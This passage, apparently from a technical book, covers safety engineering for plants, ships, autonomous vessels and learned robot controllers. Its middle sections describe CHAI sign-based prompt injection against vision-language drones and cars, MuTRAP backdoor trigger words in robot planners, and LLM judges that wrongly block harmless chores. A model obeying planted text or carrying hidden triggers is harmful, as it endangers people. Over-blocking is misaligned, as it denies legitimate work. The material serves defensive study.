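Separating the safety system from other networks provides most of its protection against an intruder. The system needs only its own sensors, logic and valves, so it can work without a network connection. Plants connect it anyway, because operators want to see its status and engineers want to change its program without walking to the cabinet. For status monitoring, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets data leave the safety network but lets nothing in. To change the program, engineers have to go to the cabinet with a key. Industrial security standards describe how to divide a plant's networks this way, but engineers can still leave the key in the switch.

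A relief valve works whatever program the controllers are running, and so does a shutdown circuit built from relays, like the emergency stop on the caged ABB arm. Each device does only one thing, and someone has to go to it to change its limit. To survive an intrusion into both its control and safety systems, a plant needs at least one such device for every serious hazard, sized for the worst upset an intruder could cause, including upsets too unlikely to happen by accident.

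## Safety systems in crewed and autonomous ships

Unlike an industrial plant, a ship has no single safe state, because it keeps moving when its machinery stops. A 100,000-tonne ship that loses its engine at 4 metres per second (about 8 knots) has as much kinetic energy as nearly 1,200 cars at motorway speed, and it can travel another kilometre or more. Its rudder also becomes much less effective without the propeller pushing water past it.

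In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and about four minutes later hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed. Six road workers died. US accident investigators traced the first blackout to a loose wire. An intruder who cut a ship's power at the same point would also leave its crew about four minutes to respond.

### Where stopping is safe

The time a crew has to respond after losing the engine depends almost entirely on where the ship is. The distances and speeds in the table are illustrative.

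| Where the engine stops | Nearest danger | Ship's speed | Time until contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Land 50 km downwind | 1 m/s, drifting | 14 hours |
| Off a coast | Rocks 2 km downwind | 0.5 m/s, drifting | 67 minutes |
| Channel | Bridge pier 800 m ahead | 4 m/s | A little over 3 minutes |
| Harbour | Quay 50 m ahead | 0.5 m/s | Under 2 minutes |

The time to hazard is shorter than the time until contact, because an anchor needs time to grip and a tug needs time to arrive. In the channel, the safest option is often to keep the engine running until the ship is past the bridge.

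Ships' engines have automatic shutdowns like those in a plant, for example when lubricating oil pressure is lost, and voting between sensors works the same way in both. On many ships, the officer on the bridge can override some of these shutdowns, because ruining the engine is better than running aground. Near land, a shutdown triggered by a false oil pressure reading could be enough to cause an accident.

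### The rule for new ships

Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them. Their international association, IACS, sets minimum requirements for resisting intrusions. Its main document, *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), or UR E26, covers the ship as a whole, while a companion, UR E27, covers the individual systems that suppliers deliver.

UR E26 applies to passenger ships and to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, if the owner signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. It is only guidance for smaller cargo ships, fishing vessels and warships. Ships often sail for more than 20 years, so much of the world's fleet will remain outside the rule for a long time.

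#### Separate security zones

IACS requires designers to group the ship's computers into security zones and to let only explicitly allowed traffic cross between them. Computers that provide required safety functions get separate zones that share no network hardware with the others. Navigation and communication systems must be in a different zone from the engines and cargo equipment. Passenger and office networks count as untrusted, so an intruder who enters through the guest Wi-Fi must cross at least one boundary to reach the engine controls. In the car that Checkoway and colleagues tested, by contrast, an intruder in the media player could reach the brakes.

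Each zone must keep working when the crew cuts it off, perhaps with a marked switch or by pulling out a cable. This requires somebody on board who can reach the device and knows when to cut off the zone. Having a crew also reduces the need for some electronic protection. For example, a console that operators need immediately can work without a login if it is in an area with controlled access.

#### Local control

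The international SOLAS convention on safety at sea requires ships to have local controls, which let the crew run vital machinery from beside it. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) calls this "a fundamental principle for manned vessels" and applies it to intrusions as well. The local controls, including their displays, must be independent of the main control system. If the bridge computer sends false rudder orders, an engineer at the steering gear can disconnect the computer and move the rudder directly. Before delivery, the shipbuilder disconnects every network from the local controls and demonstrates to the classification society that they still work.

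Local manual control is probably the strongest protection in UR E26, because it works whatever the intruder has done to the rest of the ship, but it is slow. If the officer on watch needs two minutes to realise that the ship is not responding properly, and an engineer needs four more to reach the steering gear and take over, a ship approaching a bridge in a channel may already have hit it. Crews can shorten the delay by posting people at the machinery before entering confined waters.

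The network test is also less frequent than a plant's yearly proof test. After delivery, IACS asks owners to repeat it at the periodic special survey only if they have modified the systems. SOLAS requires crews to practise emergency steering at least every three months, but they can do that with the networks connected.

#### Fallback to a minimal risk condition

When an intrusion stops a system from doing its job, IACS requires the system to fall back to a minimal risk condition, which it describes as a "stable, stopped condition". This requirement applies to the affected computer system rather than the whole ship, and stopping the ship would be the wrong response in the channel. IACS also accepts handing control to another system or a person, and notes that the right condition may differ between a port approach and the open sea. In one of its examples of a safe response, the system maintains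 its outputs to essential services, such as propulsion and steering.

Designers have to specify a safe state for each control function in advance. For the rudder, they might choose to hold the last angle, which is fine in a straight channel but dangerous at the end of a bend. No fixed choice suits both, so a preset safe state works best when a crew can see where the ship is heading and take over.

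The fallback also works only if something detects the intrusion. The compulsory test floods the network with traffic, which is easy to notice, but a false rudder order in an ordinary message adds no unusual traffic. A ship could therefore pass this test and still obey the order.

#### Detectors that only watch

Shipowners may install intrusion detection systems, but IACS does not allow these to trigger protective functions that could affect the ship's systems. If a detector raised one false alarm a month and every alarm automatically disconnected part of the ship's systems, a ship that spends 5% of its time in channels and harbours would have a false disconnection there about once every 20 months. In a fleet of 100 such ships, this would happen more than once a week.

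A detector that only monitors avoids this, but someone has to understand the alarm and act on it. IACS recommends training the people who use the detector but does not require it. A merchant crew is unlikely to include a security specialist, and even a specialist would struggle to interpret an unfamiliar alarm in the three minutes before the ship reaches a bridge.

#### Responses that avoid shutdown

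Every ship needs an incident response plan, with a paper copy in case the computers fail. The plan must prioritize responses that avoid both a shutdown and a switch to local control, such as transferring control to a standby unit so the engine and rudder keep working without interruption.

Switching to a backup unit works well when a component breaks, but it may not work against an intruder, who may already have altered both units. It therefore makes most sense when there is no time for anything else. A crew that suspects tampering in the open sea, with hours to spare, would do better to go straight to local control.

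### Ships without a crew

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships that operate remotely or autonomously, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. In the resolution introducing the Code, IMO recognises that its existing rules do not fully address the safe operation of these ships. The Code has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. According to IMO (2026), a remotely operated or autonomous ship must be as safe and secure as a conventional one and must also comply with the SOLAS safety convention.

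That is difficult where people provide the existing protection. The table covers five things that people on board should be able to do under UR E26.

| Task of the crew | Difficulty on a ship without one |
|---|---|
| Accept each remote connection before it opens | The ship may be under remote control all the time, so somebody has to consent in advance |
| Cut off a compromised zone by switch or cable | The order to disconnect has to travel over a network that the intruder may control |
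| Run the engine or rudder from beside it | The nearest engineer may be hours away |
| Investigate signs of intrusion | People ashore see only the data that the ship sends them |
| Abort a faulty remote update and restore the old version | The remote centre or the ship's own software has to notice the fault |

IACS allows classification societies to consider unusual designs for local control case by case, so an uncrewed ship could still gain approval. Its designers would have to show that an onboard system can do the engineer's job without relying on the network.

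#### Remote operation centres

People ashore supervise or steer these ships from a remote operations centre. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) describes a provision that lets a country's maritime authority designate such a centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge and as part of its machinery space. The provision is in a chapter on training and watchkeeping, so it probably matters most for deciding who may stand watch. A watchkeeper ashore sends orders to the ship over a radio or satellite link instead of a few metres of cable.

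Some delegations at the committee thought the Code did not sufficiently cover connectivity and network governance. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight scheme like the one for maritime distress communications. A centre that serves several ships has the same weakness as a robotaxi control room.

#### Fallback responses

A ship that loses its link, or can no longer operate within its design limits, needs a planned fallback. It could stop and drift, drop anchor, hold position with its propellers and thrusters, or continue slowly to a waiting area.

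Drifting requires almost no working equipment, but it is safe only far from land and other traffic. An anchor works without the engine, but only in fairly shallow water and at low speed. Holding position requires power, propulsion and accurate position data, and continuing to a waiting area also requires steering and a way to avoid other ships. The fallbacks useful near a bridge therefore depend on the most software, so an intruder has more ways to disrupt them.

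If every loss of the link to shore triggers the same fallback, an intruder can also choose where the fallback happens by blocking the link there. Stopping, for example, would be a poor response 800 metres before a bridge. The ship needs to choose its fallback according to its position, without help from shore.

### Human oversight and the definition of autonomy

The IMO considers a ship autonomous if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention. It also emphasises human oversight and holds the master responsible at all times, even when the master is not on board. Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that these positions seem to contradict each other. She finds the same conflict in a draft of the Code, which acknowledged but did not resolve it. The draft also required a minimum safe number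 of personnel on board, so she doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

Friedman raises a similar question about the remote centres. If a centre can run without people, it lacks the human element that IMO promises to preserve, but if it needs them, the ship may not count as autonomous. She worked from the draft Code because the final text was not yet public, so details may have changed, but IMO's announcement of the adopted Code still contains both the definition and the emphasis on oversight.

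Industry representatives see less of a problem with the conflicting definitions. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), written by a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. On this view, a ship can steer itself while a person supervises the voyage, much as an officer supervises an autopilot. That seems a reasonable answer, and Friedman herself notes that a ship can count as autonomous even if only some of its functions run without people.

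The answer does not specify how much a supervisor must be able to do. If oversight means being able to intervene, a ship that loses its link is no longer under oversight and should start its fallback. If it means only monitoring the voyage and answering for it afterwards, the ship could carry on. A ship that loses its link just before a bridge would therefore behave differently under each reading, so designers need to know which one applies.

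IACS (2026) records that a working group finalised the provisions on manning, training and other human matters in October 2025, after most of the other chapters. The committee then planned an "experience-building phase", in which countries collect evidence from ships that follow the voluntary Code. Shipping Australia describes the phase as a stress test, because the Code is untested in real-world use. Some practical experience exists, including Japanese trials with four ships and two remote centres.

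In May, the committee's working group ran out of time to design the phase, so the committee has to take this up at its next session, on 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force in 2032, but several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 (IMO).

### False satellite positions

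The right fallback depends on where the ship is, and most ships rely on satellites for their position. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver loses its position and normally raises an alarm. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the receiver may continue without warning. The false position then reaches the electronic chart, the autopilot if it is following a planned track, and the broadcasts that report the ship's position to other vessels.

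Analysts suspected satellite navigation interference in two serious accidents in 2025. On 10 May the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and the maritime data company Windward linked the grounding to false satellite positions. On 17 June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates, near the Strait of Hormuz, where interference was affecting hundreds of ships a day. The Emirati energy ministry said preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. A false position could contribute to such a misjudgement, but there seems to be no published official finding that interference caused either accident.

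Like the forged GPS signals that can mislead a car, this interference corrupts an input without compromising the control software. Security zones and logins do not block it, because the false signal arrives through the antenna like a genuine one.

Comparing a ship's satellite position with something that does not depend on satellites, such as radar, water depth or landmarks, can reveal a false signal. Suppose a ship is following the centre of a channel 300 metres wide when a false signal starts pushing it sideways at 0.3 metres per second. The ship leaves the channel after about 8 minutes, while the chart still shows it in the middle. If an officer checks the radar distance to the shore every 6 minutes, the ship will be at most 108 metres off course at the first check. If the checks are 15 minutes apart, the ship may leave the channel before the officer notices.

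An intruder inside the navigation system could defeat the comparison between the radar picture and the satellite position by altering both. UR E26 requires navigation to be separate from the engines, but it does not require the radar and the satellite receiver to be in different zones. On a ship without a crew, the comparison has to be made automatically or ashore, and no officer is aboard to resolve a disagreement by looking outside.

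IMO is also introducing a new radio system, VDES, as an alternative to the one ships now use to broadcast their positions. VDES adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing, and IMO expects the rules to take effect on 1 January 2028. Authentication can show that a message came from a particular ship, but if false satellite signals have caused that ship to miscalculate its position, the authenticated message will still give the wrong position.

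## How learned controllers differ from rule-based ones

A signature on control software shows that the file came from its maker unaltered, but the file may still make the machine do something dangerous. Engineers can reduce that risk in a rule-based controller by reading the program, whereas they mostly have to run a learned controller and observe what it does.

Suppose the delivery robot has to slow down near people. In a rule-based version, engineers write a line that caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second whenever the nearest person is within 3 metres. In a learned version, they record careful staff steering the robot through crowds, and a training program adjusts millions of parameters until the robot's commands match the recordings. On an ordinary pavement the two robots might behave identically. (The rule-based one would probably still use machine learning to spot the people.)

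| | Rule-based controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| How engineers specify behaviour | They write the logic or equations | They choose the data and the goal, and training sets the parameters |
| What a reviewer can read | Each condition and what follows from it | The code that runs the model, but not the reason for a command |
| What tests can cover | Every combination of inputs, if the program is small | A sample of situations |
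| How engineers notice an altered copy | A failed signature check or a changed line | A failed signature check or odd behaviour |
| How failure looks | Usually the same wrong action every time | Often a plausible command, which may vary between similar situations |
| What counts as a command | A fixed list of messages and readings | Potentially anything the sensors pick up |
| How engineers repair it | They change the faulty line and retest | They retrain or replace the model and retest all of it |

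### Reading, testing and signing

A reviewer can read the rule-based robot's program to find out what it does when a person is 2.9 metres away. The reviewer has to test the learned robot at that distance, and the result does not establish what it will do at 2.8 metres. CISA and its partner agencies list this lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors hard to diagnose and systems hard to audit. They consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate in industrial plants.

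Tests can't fill the gap completely. Engineers can try every input of a small shutdown program, but a grayscale camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so they test a sample. If a robot gets through 3,000 varied test situations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about one in a thousand such situations. This applies only to situations like the ones they tested, and an attacker will look for others.

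Signature checks work equally well on learned and rule-based controllers. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from the whole file, and changing one parameter in a billion changes the hash just as changing one line of code does. The check has to cover the running copy, because malware can alter a controller's memory and leave the stored program unchanged, as Triton did. The check cannot catch a fault that someone trained into the model before the maker signed it. It would also miss a malicious line of ladder logic added before signing, but a reviewer has some chance of spotting that line.

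A learned controller's fingerprint changes with every retraining, so a new fingerprint is not a sign of tampering. If the maker retrains every month, an intruder who can alter the training data or interfere with the release process has twelve chances a year to compromise the controller.

When a learned controller fails, engineers may struggle to reproduce the failure. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build randomness into large language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Learned controllers are also harder to repair. Engineers can raise the rule-based robot's threshold from 3 metres to 4 and know that nothing else in the program has changed, but retraining the learned robot with more examples of crowds changes parameters that also affect how it crosses roads.

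### Surroundings read as instructions

Rule-based software accepts commands only from a fixed list. A fake "80" sign might fool a car that reads speed limits, but no sign can make the car turn left unless its designers wrote a rule for turning left in response to a sign. Large vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, have no such list. Robot makers want them because they can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for, but the same flexibility lets them treat a stranger's sign as an instruction.

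*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests how often this happens. The attacker puts a readable sign where the camera will see it, but never breaks into the machine or touches it. The attacker knows the robot's task and general instructions, and can experiment beforehand with the same model.

The researchers tested three tasks. A drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing, a driving system called DriveLM had to choose an action from road photographs, and a drone tracker called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. They ran each task with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL, a smaller open model. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the success rates on images they had not used when designing the signs.

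| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Car tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving images even with no sign in view, so the sign explains only part of its 51% attack success rate. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer much less often than InternVL without a sign, but much more often with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better ability to read text.

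The driving attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o on the images used to design the signs. For drone landing, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives a success rate of 68.1% and the paper gives 72.75%, probably because the two draw on different versions of the study.

These figures are for answers to still images. The researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the drone flew itself and its camera view changed as it moved. One roof was clear and the other was littered with debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

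The signs also worked on a small real robot car. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o chose to go ahead in about 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. In one case, the model's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as a reason for thinking it was safe to proceed. Such explanations are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but this one suggests that the model had detected the obstacle.

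All of these were research systems, and the test car took its driving commands directly from a language model. A production car with separate emergency braking might have stopped anyway. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may resist better, though probably not completely. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone can ever rule out prompt injection entirely. It also reports that when attackers had ten attempts, they succeeded at least once against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in over 30% of test cases. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 3.5% per attempt, and a sign beside a busy road gets a new attempt with every passing vehicle.

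Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of images, training models to ignore it, or proving that a small patch of an image cannot change the model's answer, but they did not test any of these defenses. Filtering suits cars poorly because they have to obey written signs, such as one saying that the bridge ahead is closed. UC Santa Cruz says the group will look at authenticating written instructions, which might suit a warehouse better than public roads, where hundreds of different authorities put up signs.

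### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour deliberately trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors built into robot planners, which are language models that turn a request such as "serve apple" into a list of steps. Robots often share a general-purpose model on a central server and add a small set of parameters tuned for a particular job, such as kitchen work. The researchers put the backdoor in these added parameters and left the central model unchanged. An attacker would therefore need only to supply the tuning data or do the tuning, without access to the robot or the server.

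The experiments covered seven models, each with two trigger words. With a trigger in the request, the planner produced the complete harmful sequence in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without one, it behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. In a simulated home, planners with the backdoor completed six ordinary tasks about as often as planners without it. Average success rates ranged from 37% to 71% across both groups, so an occasional failure would have given a customer no reason to suspect sabotage.

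The researchers also ran a compromised planner on a real robot arm. When a request to serve an apple ended with a nonsense word, the robot put a toy apple on a board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, stresses that the team had deliberately compromised the model, so adding the same word to a request would not make an ordinary robot dangerous.

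A visual cue can trigger the hidden behaviour instead of words, as in TrojanRobot, an earlier attack that Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) describe. In their own tests, backdoors in models that issue robot commands worked 83% of the time on average, while the models' accuracy on normal requests stayed above 93%.

An attacker still has to deliver the trigger to the robot, perhaps by speaking to it or sending a request through its app. Gaining access to the tuning process is probably harder, but companies may be making that easier. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the MuTRAP researchers, told reporters that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and might use one trained by a third party (Patel). If that third party planted the backdoor, checking the file's signature would not reveal it, because the signature would be genuine.

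Testing could sometimes expose such a backdoor. When the researchers picked ten trigger words by older methods, random non-trigger words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method cut this to 2.5%. Even at that rate, a tester who added random words to 200 requests would see about five harmful plans, but the tester would have to think of adding nonsense to a kitchen robot's instructions. A much lower rate would take thousands of requests to detect. Once the backdoor is found, replacing the add-on is a fairly simple way to remove it, but retuning on the same poisoned data would put it back.

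#### A second model as judge

In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried using another language model to check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The checker keeps only the objects that matter to the plan, then goes through the steps in order, updating a record of where each object is. This should help with harm that builds up over several steps, such as when a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and throws the box away six steps later.

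The researchers started from 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave, either in one block or scattered among harmless steps. They compared the step-by-step check with showing the judge the whole plan at once. The table gives the results for three of the six models they used as judges.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Flagged plans that were harmful, whole plan | Flagged plans that were harmful, step by step |
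|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

The step-by-step check made these judges worse, leading them to flag robots for walking towards a bin or discarding clean towels. Assuming the test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini wrongly stopped about 7% of harmless plans when it saw them whole and about 43% when it checked them step by step. Few people would keep a household robot that refused two in five harmless chores. The step-by-step check did help the other three judges, which were much weaker to begin with and caught between 51% and 79% of harmful plans when they saw them whole.

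Even the best judge missed about one harmful plan in 22. If the misses were independent, an attacker with five tries would have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting a harmful plan through. PROTEA also relies on an untampered judge and an accurate record of the robot's surroundings. If the same supplier tuned both the planner and the judge, one compromise could disable both.

The check needs two model calls per step, so a 20-step plan needs 40. At one second per call, the 40-second wait is acceptable before a robot starts making coffee. The check would be too slow to help a car that receives a false steering command, because the car may leave its lane in little more than a second.

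### Situations outside the training data

A learned controller can also fail without an attacker when it meets something unlike its training data. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of these networks is therefore made of straight segments, and the last segment continues beyond the range of the training data.

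Suppose a neural network learns a car's stopping distance from examples at speeds up to 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s². It matches the true curve, *v*²/16, almost perfectly in that range. If it extrapolates in a straight line beyond 20 m/s, it predicts 50 metres at 30 m/s, where the true distance is 56, and 75 metres at 40 m/s, where the true distance is 100. An engineer's formula remains correct at any speed, as long as the brakes behave as assumed. Real networks extrapolate less regularly, so their errors are harder to predict.

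In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues at Auburn University rendered familiar objects in unusual positions and found that a widely used image-recognition network misidentified them in 97% of possible poses. For example, it classified a school bus lying on its side as a snowplough. Overturned vehicles are rare in photographs, but a car that encounters one on a motorway has to recognise it quickly.

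Operating conditions can also gradually move away from those in the training data. CISA and its partners call this model drift and warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. An intruder could cause the same problem on purpose, for example by changing a sensor's calibration so that its readings fall outside the range the controller learned from. The intruder would not need to know the controller's parameters.

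Rule-based controllers also fail in unforeseen situations, but their engineers can write down the conditions they assumed and make the machine stop when those no longer hold. A learned controller has no list of assumed conditions unless someone adds one.

### Learned control in industrial plants

Despite these weaknesses, learned controllers already run some industrial equipment. In March 2022 the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that an AI had controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 consecutive days. The column used waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, which made its liquid level hard to keep steady. Conventional automation had not managed this, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand.

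The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error according to a score. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so Yokogawa trained the AI on a simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the column. By the companies' own account, the column maintained product quality and used about 40% less steam than under manual control. The plant formally adopted the system in 2023, after it had run for almost a year.

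In 2018, Google described a similar arrangement for cooling its data centres. An AI in the cloud chose the settings every few minutes, and the local control system checked each one against a list of safety limits before applying it. Operators could switch back to rule-based control at any time.

Those separate checks matter because reinforcement learning does not by itself keep a controller within limits. The simplest way to teach a limit is to subtract points for breaking it, but the controller can then learn to risk breaking it when the expected reward exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose running a reactor hotter earns 2 extra points an hour, and exceeding the pressure limit loses 100. If the hotter setting carries a 1% chance an hour of exceeding the limit, the expected penalty is only 1 point an hour, so the controller learns to run hot. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes the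 expected penalty 10 points an hour, and the controller backs off, but this works only if the simulator models the 1% chance accurately.

Some methods treat the safety limit as a constraint separate from the score. A common form maximises the expected score while keeping the expected number of violations below a chosen figure. Because this limits only the average, a controller that behaves perfectly 999 times and bursts a vessel on the thousandth could satisfy it. This is a strong reason to keep the shutdown system and the relief valve outside the learned controller.

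#### The agencies' position

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, warned that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Their reasons were that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators.

The wording does not ban all learned control. The document lists small predictive models inside local controllers among the uses of AI, and it places language models mainly in the business network, where they work on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise keeping a human in the loop when AI controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want plants to set performance thresholds below which control returns to a system without AI.

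Whether the Yokogawa column meets this advice depends on what "in the loop" means. No operator approved each valve movement, but the liquid level in a column changes slowly enough for someone to watch it and take over. The advice would be much harder to apply to a robot arm or a car.

The agencies point out that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial plants. Operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Plants are not required to follow the guidance.

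### Advantages of learned controllers

A learned controller can be better than a rule-based one at absorbing disturbances. In 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich and Intel reported on a four-legged robot whose walking controller had trained only in simulation, on hard ground. The robot crossed mud, snow, loose rubble and running water, none of which had been in its training. In contrast to the stopping-distance network, this example shows that training with many random disturbances can produce behaviour that still works well outside the training conditions, though engineers usually have to test the controller to find out how far.

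The same robustness might help against some tampering. If an intruder adds a small false offset to a leg motor's commands, the controller may compensate as it would on a slippery stone. This could also make the intrusion harder to notice, because the robot would keep walking normally. Robustness does not help if the intruder replaces the commands altogether.

#### Proving what a network will do

For small networks, engineers can prove that a property holds for every input in a range instead of only testing samples. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises when to turn and how sharply. Its rules were originally stored in a table of over 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so developers trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

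In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked these networks against stated requirements, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 units that output either zero or their input. Fixing which units are at zero turns the network into a set of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one.

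Most of those cases don't matter. For example, a unit might compute *a* + *b* − 3 and output zero if the result is negative. If *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −3 and −1, so the unit always outputs zero and half of the cases can be ignored. The Stanford method split a unit into two cases only when it had to. It proved several of the requirements, timed out on some, and found a specific input for which a network violated one.

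Later tools use graphics processors to calculate such ranges for thousands of units at a time. They settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds or minutes. Researchers have compared the tools in an annual competition since 2020. The tools can now handle networks with millions of parameters for narrow questions, such as whether slight noise could change how a network labels one image.

Trying to prove that a learned controller meets a requirement across a range of inputs would also expose some faults trained in before signing, because the proof would fail if a backdoor broke the requirement within that range. The proof would apply only to the exact parameters the engineers checked, which makes the signature check more valuable because it can detect later changes to them.

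Robot planners are well beyond the reach of these verification methods, partly because the planners have billions of parameters. The more fundamental problem is stating the requirement. Engineers can write "another aircraft is 500 metres ahead" as a range of numbers, but nobody has a formula that covers every camera image of a child stepping off a kerb. Verification is a realistic goal for a learned controller that takes in a few measured quantities, such as one that runs a distillation column.

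#### Ordinary flaws remain the usual way in

Most known intrusions into vehicles, robots and plants did not involve machine learning. Intruders and researchers exploited missing authentication, shared keys, default passwords and excessive trust between devices on internal networks. If Unitree had replaced every learned part of its G1 humanoid with rules, the robot's Bluetooth flaws would still have given an intruder control of it. The main exception is a spoken prompt injection that took over a Unitree robot at a hacking competition in Shanghai.

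CHAI and MuTRAP are also laboratory results, and there seems to be no public case of anyone using either method to cause harm. That may change as more robots run on language models. For now, a maker with a limited security budget would probably prevent more harm by authenticating messages on the internal network than by hardening the model, though a robot that takes spoken or written instructions from strangers needs both.

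## Safety filters and fallback controllers

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can still limit what it does to the machine. They can put a safety filter, a small component that changes or blocks any command that would break a stated limit, between the controller and the actuators. The delivery robot's speed monitor is a crude filter because it can only cut the power. A better filter lets the robot keep driving wherever that is safe. Because the filter checks every command regardless of its source, it can also limit what an intruder can do after taking over the controller, as long as the intruder has not altered the filter too.

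### The Simplex design

Many filters build on a design called Simplex. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) aimed to let engineers replace control software on a running machine without a bug in the new version causing an accident. They were concerned with unintentional errors rather than attacks, and they demonstrated the design on a process that deposits thin films from a gas.

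In Simplex, a complex controller runs the machine because it performs best. Simplex also has a safety controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a decision module that checks each command before it takes effect. The decision module allows a command only if the machine could still recover after carrying it out. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over. A plant's shutdown system is similar, but it stops production, whereas a Simplex safety controller can keep the machine running.

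*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently break no limit, from recoverable states, where the safety controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to act slightly before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable states, because it checks only at intervals. At ten checks a second, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres between checks.

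In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) has the decision module reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest, without judging whether they are good. He calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". His example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate controller developed for that aircraft and a simpler one derived from the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the simpler controller could also handle.

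The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce run time assurance, the general name for a monitor with a backup that can overrule the main controller.

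The backup controller does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not verify it again when the main controller changes. This suits a learned main controller, which changes with every retraining.

A safety filter prevents only the hazards its designers specified. An intruder who controls a delivery robot with a perfect collision filter could still park it across the entrance to a fire station. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

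### The filter as an optimisation

Simplex switches from one controller to the other. Other safety filters adjust the requested command only as much as they need to. In each cycle, such a filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (*u* − *u*ᵣ)² over all *u* in *U*, subject to φ̇(*x*, *u*) ≤ −λφ(*x*)

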